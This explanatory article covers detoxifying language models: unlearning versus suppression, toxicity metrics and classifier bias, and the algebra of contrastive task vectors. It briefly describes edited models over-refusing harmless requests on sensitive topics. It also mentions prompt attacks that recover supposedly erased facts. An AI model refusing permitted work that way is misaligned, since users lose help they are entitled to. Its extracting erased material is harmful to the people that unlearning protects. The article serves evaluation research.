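# Suppressing toxic output in language models with contrastive task vectors and constrained unlearning

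## What it means to suppress or remove toxic output

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large collection of writing, mostly from the web, and because some of that writing is abusive, the model learns to produce abuse too. Toxic output is text that a classifier or human raters judge abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning. Developers can try to prevent it by cleaning the training text, screening the model's output, or editing the trained model. One way to edit the model uses a contrastive task vector, which is the difference in parameters between a copy trained further on toxic text and a copy trained further on matched clean text. Developers subtract this difference from the model's parameters to try to remove the toxicity. Another way is constrained unlearning, which trains the model to stop producing toxic text under an explicit limit on how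 much ability it may lose, or on which of its parts may change.

An early example of the problem comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gave the model the harmless half-sentence "So, I'm starting to think she's full" and collected continuations. One began "of water" and drifted into a memory of trying to swim, while another began "of shit". A different prompt was about some men who had started swearing at the narrator. One continuation contained no insult worse than "names", but another contained a string of misogynist slurs and a scene of sexual assault. The paper sampled 25 continuations for each prompt and found at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the prompts that an automatic classifier had rated non-toxic.

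Someone who edits GPT-2 and claims to have fixed its toxic output could mean several different things. Distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

### Weights, internal states and fine-tuning

GPT-2 writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and whatever it has written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule draws one, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole continuation y is therefore a product:

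P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training adjusts the model so that it gives more probability to the token that came next in the training text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) notes that a model trained this way on a corpus that includes toxic documents will therefore learn some of the structure of toxic language. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums.

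A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. They are arranged in layers, and each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and turns it into a new list for the next layer. These intermediate lists are the model's internal states. They depend on the input text, while the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) trains fewer parameters. For a grid of weights W, the trainer freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematisation of unlearning methods for language models, infer that an adapter cannot truly erase anything, because the base model stays unchanged. This is clearly right when the adapter is a separate file that anyone can delete.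 But if a developer merges BA into W and releases only the sum, the release no longer contains the original weights, and only testing can show whether the model still has the ability the adapter was trained to remove.

Unlearning methods usually work from two collections of examples. The forget set shows what the model should stop producing, and the retain set shows what it should still do well. A common recipe fine-tunes the model to minimise

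L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

where L_forget falls as the forget examples become less likely, L_retain rises as the model gets worse on the retain examples, and λ sets how much the editor cares about the damage.

### Rarer, less disposed, or unable

In the weakest sense, suppressing toxic output means making it rarer on a particular set of prompts, with a particular sampling method. This can be done without changing the model. Gehman and colleagues tried a word filter on GPT-2 that set the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero, and turning the filter off restores the original model's output. With the filter on, the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%, which means that most of what the classifier flagged did not depend on the listed words.

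A stronger claim is that the model itself is less disposed to toxicity. One can write the disposition as an average over prompts of the total probability that the model gives to toxic continuations:

average over x of Σ P(y | x), summed over every toxic y

Nobody can compute that sum, so researchers estimate it from samples, and the estimate's accuracy depends on which prompts they choose. Gehman and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents that did not overlap with the test prompts. The chance of at least one toxic output in 25 tries fell from 48% to 23% on non-toxic prompts and from 88% to 59% on toxic ones. The model's tendency to produce toxic text had weakened, but with 25 tries at a toxic prompt it still did so more often than not. This led the team to ask whether further training can ever make a model fully "forget" toxic training data.

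The strongest claim, that the model can no longer produce toxic text, is never literally true, because the model's last step gives every token, and therefore every insult, a probability above zero. Requiring that no attack can extract the text does not help either. Ren and colleagues report that an attacker who directly optimises the numbers fed into the first layer can extract text the model has never seen, so success with a strong enough attack is little evidence of what the model had stored.

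A model's ability to produce toxic output can be considered removed if regaining it would take about as much training as learning it from scratch. Suppression means only that toxic output has become rarer, whether or not the ability remains. An edit is shallow if it reduces toxic output but leaves the ability easy to recover.

Suppressing toxic output is often very different from removing a model's ability to produce it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a GPT-2 that became less toxic after training on preferences between pairs of texts, though the weights that promote toxic words hardly changed. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask a capability and leave the patterns behind it largely intact. Much of their evidence concerns hazardous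 knowledge, so it strongly suggests the same is true of toxicity but does not establish it.

### The model that never saw the toxic text

To know how much training it takes to learn toxicity from nothing, one needs a model that has not learned it. The ideal comparison is a copy trained from scratch in the same way on the same data with the toxic part left out. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the term "machine unlearning", state the standard formally. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. An unlearning procedure is exact if the edited model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained on D without F. (It is a distribution because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give different weights.) The procedure is approximate if some chosen distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ. The distance may compare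 weights, or it may compare behaviour on a given range of prompts. One popular version borrows from differential privacy and requires, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[edited model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are small, an observer could hardly tell which of the two they had been given.

Such a comparison model rarely exists, because retraining a large model costs too much and an outside researcher may have neither the original data nor the training pipeline. For toxicity, there is also no list of the documents in the forget set F, so someone has to choose them with a classifier and a threshold. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tried five thresholds on the Pile, a large public corpus. The most lenient discarded under 1% of the documents and the strictest about 40%.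 Each threshold gives a different forget set, and therefore a different "ideal" model.

Still, they did the retraining, with models of 1.5 billion weights, and the results are the best available evidence of how a model behaves without toxic training data. Under the strictest filter, toxic generation fell by an average of 31% across three measures, compared with a model trained on everything. On one of these, a set of prompts about gender, race and religion designed to elicit bias, the share of highly toxic continuations fell from 4.6% to 2.2%. Toxic generation did not fall to zero on any of the three measures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found the same in a smaller experiment with Olmo-1B, an open model of about a billion weights. They trained it on filtered web text alone and, in other runs, added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for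 abuse. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model with no 4chan data scored 31 on the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared with 46 for a model whose data was 10% 4chan.

Some of the remaining toxic output must come from toxic text that the filters missed, and some from test prompts that are themselves toxic. The ideal comparison model for deletion therefore still produces some abuse, and an edit could overshoot the formal standard by pushing toxic output well below the retrained model's level. Li and colleagues did something like this when they pushed the internal states of their clean-data model away from toxicity while it was writing. Its toxicity score fell from 31 to 13, but it became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Anyone who wanted a polite model would call the lower score an improvement, though the change takes the model further from the one that defines successful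 deletion.

When full retraining isn't feasible, Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to name the best substitute and say what it stands in for. The substitute might be a smaller retrained model or the last checkpoint saved before the unwanted data was introduced. That checkpoint is easy to get when a researcher has deliberately fine-tuned a model to be toxic. For toxicity learned in the original training, small retrained models such as those of Longpre and colleagues are almost the only substitutes available.

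### Why toxicity is unlike a dangerous fact

Much of the research on removal concerns hazardous knowledge, where retraining without the unwanted text works more as hoped. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models did poorly on questions about the subject and still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. That comes close to removal in the strict sense, although the filtered models could still use such information when a passage in the prompt supplied it.

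Toxicity is more like the skill than the facts. A model that has never read how to culture a particular pathogen cannot easily work it out from other things it knows. Producing the sentence about the woman who is "full of shit" requires no such specialized knowledge. It uses common words in a common idiom, and many demeaning sentences contain no word that a filter would list. GPT-2's toxicity is mostly a tendency to combine ordinary material in certain ways in certain contexts. This fits the scale of difficulty that Barez and colleagues describe. The influence of specific training examples is the easiest thing to remove, followed by knowledge spread over many examples. Capabilities that arise when several basic competences combine are the hardest to remove, because no identifiable set of examples is responsible for them.

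Complete removal may also be undesirable. A model needs some internal representation of abuse to moderate comments or to decline to join in. Barez and colleagues make the general point that safeguards may depend on the knowledge developers would like to delete. The retrained models give this some support, though less than one might expect. Under the strictest filter on the Pile, the ability to identify toxic text fell by only 2.7% on average, compared with a 31% fall in producing it. But Longpre and colleagues measured identification after fine-tuning each model for the task, which gave the filtered models a chance to catch up, and filtering had not removed those models' toxicity entirely.

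In the Olmo experiment, Li and colleagues used their weakest level of steering on the models' internal states. Toxicity on the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts fell from 46 to 20 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data, but only from 31 to 25 for the clean-data model, with nearly the same loss in text prediction. They attribute the difference to exposure giving the first model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the behaviour easier to steer against. The experiment covered only one small model and one family of interventions, and the benefit shrank when the share of 4chan data went above 10%. Still, it suggests that developers should often aim for a model that can recognise abuse but has little tendency to write it. However, whatever lets a model recognise abuse may also help it relearn to produce it more quickly.

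### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues think "unlearning" is the wrong name for making a model less toxic. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, with success measured against a model retrained without that data. They see making a model refuse harmful requests or write fewer insults as a worthwhile but different aim, because a policy about what the model should do defines it, rather than a dataset.

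Their best argument is that if the word covers both aims, researchers will tend to test the easier one and readers will take the results as evidence for the harder one. They point to TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, which originally compared each edited model with a retrained one. Several later papers used the questions without this comparison and counted a model as having forgotten if it failed to give the old answers. By that measure, a model that refuses every question scores perfectly, although a retrained model would often give a partly correct answer. A second example is a model trained without permission on another company's worked math solutions. The developer could stop the model from reproducing those solutions without removing the general mathematical skill it gained from them.

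They answer the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a large model by saying that a standard means the same thing even when it is hard to meet. They also accept "unlearning" as a broad term with qualifiers, such as "behaviour unlearning", provided that each qualifier has its own guarantee and test.

Ren and colleagues start from the same formal ideal, a model whose outputs match those of one retrained without the forget set, but they also include methods that do not aim for it. They sort methods by intention. Removal-intended methods, among which they count task vector subtraction, try to eliminate what the model has stored. Suppression-intended methods accept that the model may still hold the material and try to keep it out of the output. They acknowledge that a method's intention does not predict its outcome. In one experiment they cite, an attacker who added optimised nonsense to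 the prompts recovered 54% of the facts that a removal-intended method had supposedly erased.

One argument for accepting suppression is that no theory guarantees that an edit has removed the influence of chosen data from a large language model, and no test can conclusively confirm it. Many applications also don't require removal. A data-protection law may demand that a person's records leave no trace, but a company whose chatbot insults customers only needs the insults to stop. Ren and colleagues conclude that behavioural suppression may be enough if the model no longer reproduces the unwanted material under expected conditions of use, and that removal should remain a research goal.

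The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. Yoon and colleagues grant that keeping material out of the output is often enough when that is the only aim, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that most methods have not been shown to do more. The narrower definition of unlearning fits toxicity badly because the forget set depends on a classifier's threshold and the retrained model is still toxic. Most work on the subject therefore uses "unlearning" in a wider sense, for changing a trained model so that it loses the effect of chosen data, or a chosen behaviour, without retraining from scratch. This sense covers both suppression and removal. The practical argument for suppression depends heavily on the "expected conditions of use". A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has some control over those conditions, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the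 model, so further training becomes one of the conditions to expect.

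## Measuring toxicity and retained ability

To test whether an edit has made a model less toxic, researchers sample several continuations for each of a set of prompts and score each one, usually with an automatic classifier. They do the same with the unedited model for comparison. They also measure what else the edit changed, since a model that can no longer write sensible text may get a low toxicity score simply because it no longer writes recognisable insults.

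### Choosing prompts

Many studies take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset by Gehman and colleagues. They scored sentences from an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus with the Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier run by Google's Jigsaw. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. Perspective classified about 22,000 of the prompts as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic. They then generated 25 continuations per prompt, each at most 20 tokens long.

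Sampling evenly across the scale makes toxic sentences far more common in the dataset than on the web, so the results don't predict how often ordinary users would see abuse. The prompts are sentence fragments, which suit a text-continuing model like GPT-2 better than a chatbot. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) ran four chat-style models of 3 to 12 billion weights on 30,000 of the prompts and scored the output with Detoxify, an open classifier. Average toxicity was around 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an edit could lower it only slightly.

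Researchers often use the dataset's challenging subset instead, which contains 1,225 prompts that led all five of the unmodified models in the original study to produce at least one highly toxic continuation. Some of these prompts are toxic themselves, while others look harmless but end with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an unedited Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion weights had a toxic share of 37% on challenging prompts and 1.7% on the rest. If a study averages the two groups, its baseline can vary widely with the mix of prompts, so it is better to report them separately. The subset also reflects the weaknesses of models from 2020 and earlier, and newer models may have others.

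### Four ways to summarise the scores

With N prompts and k continuations of each, there are N × k scores. Four summaries are common:

- **Average toxicity** is the mean of all N × k scores.
- **Toxic fraction** is the share of all continuations that score above a threshold, usually 0.5.
- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among the k continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts.
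- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above the threshold.

For GPT-2, with k = 25, Gehman and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered these figures to 0.37 and 0.57.

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of detoxification, prefers average toxicity because any threshold is a subjective choice. But the average can be the same for a model that is always slightly rude and one that is usually polite but occasionally vile. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability are more sensitive to occasional vile outputs, but they depend heavily on k, the number of samples per prompt. Suppose each sample has a 2% chance of being toxic, whatever the prompt. The chance that all 25 samples are clean is 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60, so about 40% of prompts will produce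 at least one toxic sample. For the same model, the figure would be 10% with 5 samples per prompt and 87% with 100.

Toxicity probability also changes little when an edit improves a very toxic model. If the edit halves the chance of toxic text per sample from 20% to 10%, toxicity probability over 25 samples falls only from 99.6% to 93%. And it depends on how toxicity is spread across prompts. If every prompt produced toxic text 2% of the time, toxicity probability would be about 40%. If 4% of prompts produced it half the time and the others never did, the toxic fraction would still be 2%, but toxicity probability would be about 4%. Reporting both measures helps show whether a model is slightly risky on all prompts or very risky on a few.

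The summaries can move in opposite directions. When Xie and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to their Llama model, the average maximum score on challenging prompts fell from 0.73 to 0.70, but the share of outputs scoring above 0.5 rose from 37% to 40%. Papers also use the same name for different summaries. Xie and colleagues define "toxicity probability" as a share of continuations, which is the toxic fraction in the list above, so a reader has to check the definition before comparing their figure with GPT-2's.

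### How many samples are enough

A model that produces no toxic output in a test may still have a toxic rate well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no toxic output in 1,000 independent samples is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.003, so after a clean run of 1,000 samples, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.3%. For a clean run of any large size, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. At a rate of 0.3%, a service that wrote a million replies a day would produce about 3,000 toxic ones.

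The calculation assumes independent samples. Twenty-five continuations of each of 40 prompts also make 1,000 samples, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model behaves on other prompts. For toxicity probability, the sample size is the number of prompts. An estimate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and about 5 points with 100. A fall from 40% to 35% on 100 prompts could easily be due to chance.

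Estimates of the very worst outputs need still more data. Zhou examined whether adding noise to the inputs of Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, changed how quickly its highest toxicity scores tailed off. With 2,000 prompts, the estimate used the 100 highest-scoring outputs, and the number describing the shape of the tail changed by 0.28, well above the 0.10 that Zhou had set as the smallest change worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, it changed by only 0.009. A standard test of whether the statistical model fitted the data did not show that the first result was due to chance.

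### Where classifiers go wrong

Drawing more samples reduces sampling error but not classifier error. RealToxicityPrompts reports that when three of its researchers judged 100 GPT-2 outputs, they agreed with the Perspective classifier 80% of the time, compared with 88% for human-written web documents.

Toxicity classifiers are known to over-flag African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises work by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem comes from the human labels used to train classifiers. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found a similar gap in toxic-bert, an open classifier, which gave average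 toxicity scores of 0.28 to tweets in African American English and 0.15 to tweets in standard American English. This is weaker evidence because another model had assigned the dialects and nobody checked whether the tweets were harmless.

Classifiers also react to words that name a group. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of research that used the tool, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. They also cite failures on reclaimed slurs and on counterspeech, in which someone repeats hateful language to object to it.

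Abuse without abusive words, such as a claim that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, causes the opposite error. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a set of mostly explicit online comments, but 75% of those in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate. These misses were partly due to the threshold. Perspective scored a random hateful ToxiGen text higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts but also raised more false alarms.

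False alarms matter most when toxicity is rare. Suppose 5 of an edited model's 1,000 outputs are toxic and Perspective has the same error rates as it did on Civil Comments, where it flagged 3.3% of harmless texts. It would catch about 4 of the toxic outputs and wrongly flag about 33 others, so nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes. When toxicity is this rare, a person has to read the flagged outputs and a sample of the unflagged ones.

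Comparing an edited model with the original cancels some of this error, but only if both models produce the same kind of text. An edited model can get a lower toxicity score because it no longer mentions gay people, or because it replaces slurs with polite contempt. The risk is greater when the same classifier is used to select the forget set and score the result, because training then rewards text that the classifier wrongly scores as non-toxic. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity in much of the research that relied on Perspective.

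### Why scores from different classifiers cannot be compared

As of early December 2026, Perspective still works, but only for people who already have access. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive will help people check old results, but it cannot be used to score the output of a newly edited model.

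While Perspective was available, Jigsaw sometimes retrained it without announcing the change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from about 21,700 to 11,700. They also rescored the published outputs of a detoxification method called UDDIA, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.33 to 0.24 although the text was unchanged. A researcher who scores a new edit today but copies a rival method's score from an old paper may therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from changes in the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all outputs together and publishing the text with the date of scoring.

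Different classifiers disagree far more, partly because they are built to detect different things. Perspective defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion, which is broader than abuse. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) ran two safety classifiers on the same outputs from Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model. LlamaGuard marked 0.4% of them unsafe and PolyGuard marked 28.2%. The two also disagreed about whether editing the models' attention layers had helped. Beniwal and Singh attribute this to PolyGuard penalising refusals and evasive answers as well as harmful content.

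*Breaking Bad Tokens* reports that Detoxify and Perspective ranked one set of Gemma-2-2B outputs almost identically. But the two are likely to share mistakes, because Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. Even when they rank outputs the same way, a score of 0.3 may not indicate the same level of toxicity on both.

A Perspective score of 0.3 may not mean a 30% chance that the text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues read the scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated them. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated them on an artificial dataset in which half of the texts were toxic, so the probabilities do not apply to ordinary text, where toxicity is much rarer. An open classifier with fixed weights at least lets others repeat the measurement, and a second classifier trained on different data can show whether the result depends on the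 choice of classifier.

### Checking what else changed

Beniwal and Singh also show why a toxicity score alone is not enough. When they edited ten layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model very strongly, the share of unsafe outputs fell to zero on both classifiers, but the model was producing gibberish.

What exposed the collapse was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. For a text of T tokens,

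perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. In the collapsed Llama, perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297. A gentler edit to the same model raised it only to 25 and lowered PolyGuard's unsafe rate from 38% to 32%.

Many studies compute perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexities are not directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, so it helps to divide the edited model's perplexity by the original's, as Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) do in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. The ratio is about 1.12 for the gentler Llama edit.

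A model that predicts Wikipedia text well may still have lost some of its ability to answer questions. A common test of knowledge is MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25. Researchers often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, so a model can do well without writing a sentence.

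An edited model could pass both checks and still be much less useful because of over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests because they touch on a sensitive subject. It might decline to explain why a word is a slur, or to help someone reply to a threatening message. Refusals are rarely toxic, and a model has little occasion to refuse on WikiText-2 or MMLU, so researchers would miss the problem if they relied on the usual measurements. To detect it, they have to give harmless requests on sensitive subjects to both the original and edited models and count the refusals.

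The edited model may also have lost the ability to discuss or detect abuse. A direct test is to ask the original and edited models to classify human-labelled comments without fine-tuning either one first, since fine-tuning could restore the lost ability. Measuring perplexity separately on African American English and on writing by and about gay people would also be useful. If a biased classifier was used to select the forget set, the damage may be concentrated in these kinds of text and would not show up in an average over Wikipedia.

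### Combining toxicity and ability in one score

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, proposed a single number, S-unlearning, to judge their method of editing selected layers. If toxicity is U and MMLU accuracy is R, then

S = (1 − U) × (R − 0.25) / 0.75

The second factor rescales accuracy so that anything at or below chance counts as 0 and a perfect score counts as 1. A model with toxicity 0.30 and MMLU accuracy 0.62 scores 0.70 × (0.62 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.35.

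Multiplying the two factors prevents a model from scoring well by collapsing, because accuracy at chance makes the score zero. But the product also fixes a trade-off between toxicity and knowledge that nobody has argued for. A model with toxicity 0.10 and accuracy 0.54 also scores about 0.35, so the formula treats a two-thirds cut in toxicity as equal to eight points of MMLU accuracy. A company running a children's chatbot would probably give toxicity more weight than this, and one selling a legal research tool would probably give it less.

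The score is also misleading for comparing one model with another. Atil and colleagues tested their method on four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using the challenging prompts and a classifier called TRuST. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.34 to 0.43, but Qwen2.5 scored 0.43 before editing. The useful comparison is between each model and its own unedited version, with U and R reported alongside S. Even then, S misses any problem that U and R don't measure. A model that refused every question about racism could score very well, and so could one whose toxicity would return after a little further training, which only a relearning test can detect.

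## Building a contrastive task vector and subtracting it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed saving the change and reusing it as an edit. If θ_base is the full list of weights before fine-tuning and θ_tuned the list afterwards, the task vector is

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

with the subtraction done weight by weight. Adding τ to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it moves the base model in the opposite direction:

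θ_edited = θ_base − λτ

The number λ sets how far the model's weights move. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 and subtracted the resulting vector, which made toxic output much rarer in GPT-2 Large.

Here, "task vector" always means a difference between two sets of weights. Some researchers use the term differently. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), for example, uses it for a vector in the model's internal states that summarises the examples in a prompt.

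Fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model things unrelated to toxicity, such as the topics people argue about online and the short, informal sentences they use. All of this ends up in τ, so subtracting τ can damage ordinary abilities. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a plain toxic vector from Llama-2-7B could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The edit worked better after the researchers removed the components that the toxic vector shared with vectors from seven unrelated fine-tunes, on material such as physics books and Roman novels.

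### Subtracting the clean fine-tune

A contrastive task vector deals with the shared material by subtracting a copy fine-tuned on matched clean text from the toxic copy:

c = θ_toxic − θ_clean

Both copies start from the same base, so adding and subtracting θ_base shows that c is also a difference between two task vectors:

c = (θ_toxic − θ_base) − (θ_clean − θ_base) = τ_toxic − τ_clean

Suppose both fine-tunes make the same change s, which covers topic, comment style and format. The toxic fine-tune also makes a change t of its own, and the clean one a change u. Then τ_toxic = s + t and τ_clean = s + u, so c = t − u and the shared part cancels. The edited model is

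θ_base − λc = θ_base − λt + λu

A model with three weights shows the difference from plain subtraction. Here λ is 0.5.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Toxic fine-tune | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Clean fine-tune | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| τ_toxic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| τ_clean | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Base − 0.5 τ_toxic (plain) | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
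| Base − 0.5 c (contrastive) | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

Both fine-tunes raised the first weight by 0.4, so the contrastive edit leaves it unchanged, while the plain edit lowers it to 0.8. If that weight helps the model write informal English, the plain edit makes the model somewhat worse at this for no benefit.

The other two weights show that the contrastive edit also adds part of the clean fine-tune. It lowers the second weight by 0.25, of which 0.2 comes from reversing the toxic fine-tune and 0.05 from adding half of the clean one. It also changes the third weight, which the toxic fine-tune did not change. A contrastively edited model may therefore be less toxic partly because it has learned to write like the clean comments. To find out how much this contributes, a developer can test θ_base − λτ_toxic and θ_base + λτ_clean alongside the contrastive model.

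In a real model the cancellation is rarely complete, because it requires both fine-tunes to change the same weights by the same amount. If the two copies learn the same comment style through different weights, c contains both changes, one added and one subtracted.

"Contrastive task vector" is a descriptive name, not yet a standard term. Subtracting one task vector from another is at least as old as task arithmetic itself. Ilharco and colleagues used such differences for analogies. They took a vector for judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews and added the difference between a vector for Yelp text and one for Amazon text, which improved the model's sentiment judgments on Yelp. In their toxicity experiment, they also fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, but only for comparison, and did not subtract that model from the toxic one. Later papers use the terms "style vectors", or "experts"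 and "anti-experts", for closely related constructions.

### Keeping the abilities that the clean copy gained

The base model isn't the only possible starting point. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, wanted to keep what a model had learned from ordinary instruction data, so they started from that fine-tuned model, their "expert". They trained an "anti-expert" on toxic instruction data and first tried subtracting it directly, which gives

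θ_base + τ_clean − λτ_toxic = θ_base + (1 − λ)s + u − λt

At λ = 1, this gives the same model as a full-strength contrastive edit of the base, without the shared part s. Here s includes the ability to follow instructions, and losing it may help explain why accuracy fell and the text became repetitive as λ rose in their truthfulness tests with LLaMA-7B.

Their alternative keeps the expert intact and subtracts only the part of the anti-expert that differs from it. They work on one row of a weight matrix at a time. If v_clean and v_toxic are the changes that the two fine-tunes made to a row, they scale both to length 1 and add them to get a shared direction. They then remove from v_toxic whatever lies along that direction. A little algebra shows that what remains is

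½ |v_toxic| × (v_toxic / |v_toxic| − v_clean / |v_clean|)

where |v| is the length of v. This is a contrastive vector computed row by row, after scaling the two changes to the same length. In the toxicity experiments on LLaMA-7B, the best values of λ were 1.4 and 2.0 with this method but only 0.2 and 0.4 with direct subtraction, after Hu and colleagues had excluded models that repeated themselves. The edit could therefore go further before the text broke down, although its vector is also shorter than the whole anti-expert, which accounts for some of the difference in λ.

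### Why subtraction makes toxic text less likely

The algebra so far concerns weights, but a developer wants to change the model's output probabilities. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) connect the two with a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance.

For a text x, let g(x) be the gradient of log p_base(x). This is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the log-probability of x changes as that weight increases. If the weights change by a small amount d, then

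log p_new(x) ≈ log p_base(x) + d · g(x)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Fine-tuning on toxic text changes the weights by τ_toxic, so

log p_toxic(x) − log p_base(x) ≈ τ_toxic · g(x)

Plain subtraction changes them by −λτ_toxic. Using the approximation again gives

log p_edited(x) ≈ log p_base(x) − λ [log p_toxic(x) − log p_base(x)]

Any text that toxic fine-tuning made more likely therefore becomes less likely after the subtraction. The same steps for the contrastive vector give

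log p_edited(x) ≈ log p_base(x) − λ [log p_toxic(x) − log p_clean(x)]

Suppose an insult is 100 times as likely under the toxic copy as under the clean copy. With λ = 0.5, the edit makes it about 10 times less likely, because 100 to the power 0.5 is 10. A remark about football that is equally likely under both copies keeps its original probability, even if fine-tuning on comments made it much more likely in both. But if the toxic training text contained insults and no threats, threats may be no more likely under the toxic copy than under the clean one, and the edit would then do little to suppress them.

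Lu and colleagues used the approximation to design a different method. They trained a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then sampled 640 passages from the base model, favouring words that had a higher probability under the base model than under the toxic copy. According to the approximation, the gradients of such passages point roughly along −τ_toxic, so training on them should move a model in roughly the same direction as subtracting the vector. The passages are ordinary text, so they can also be used to train models with different architectures, to which a vector of GPT-2 weights cannot be applied.

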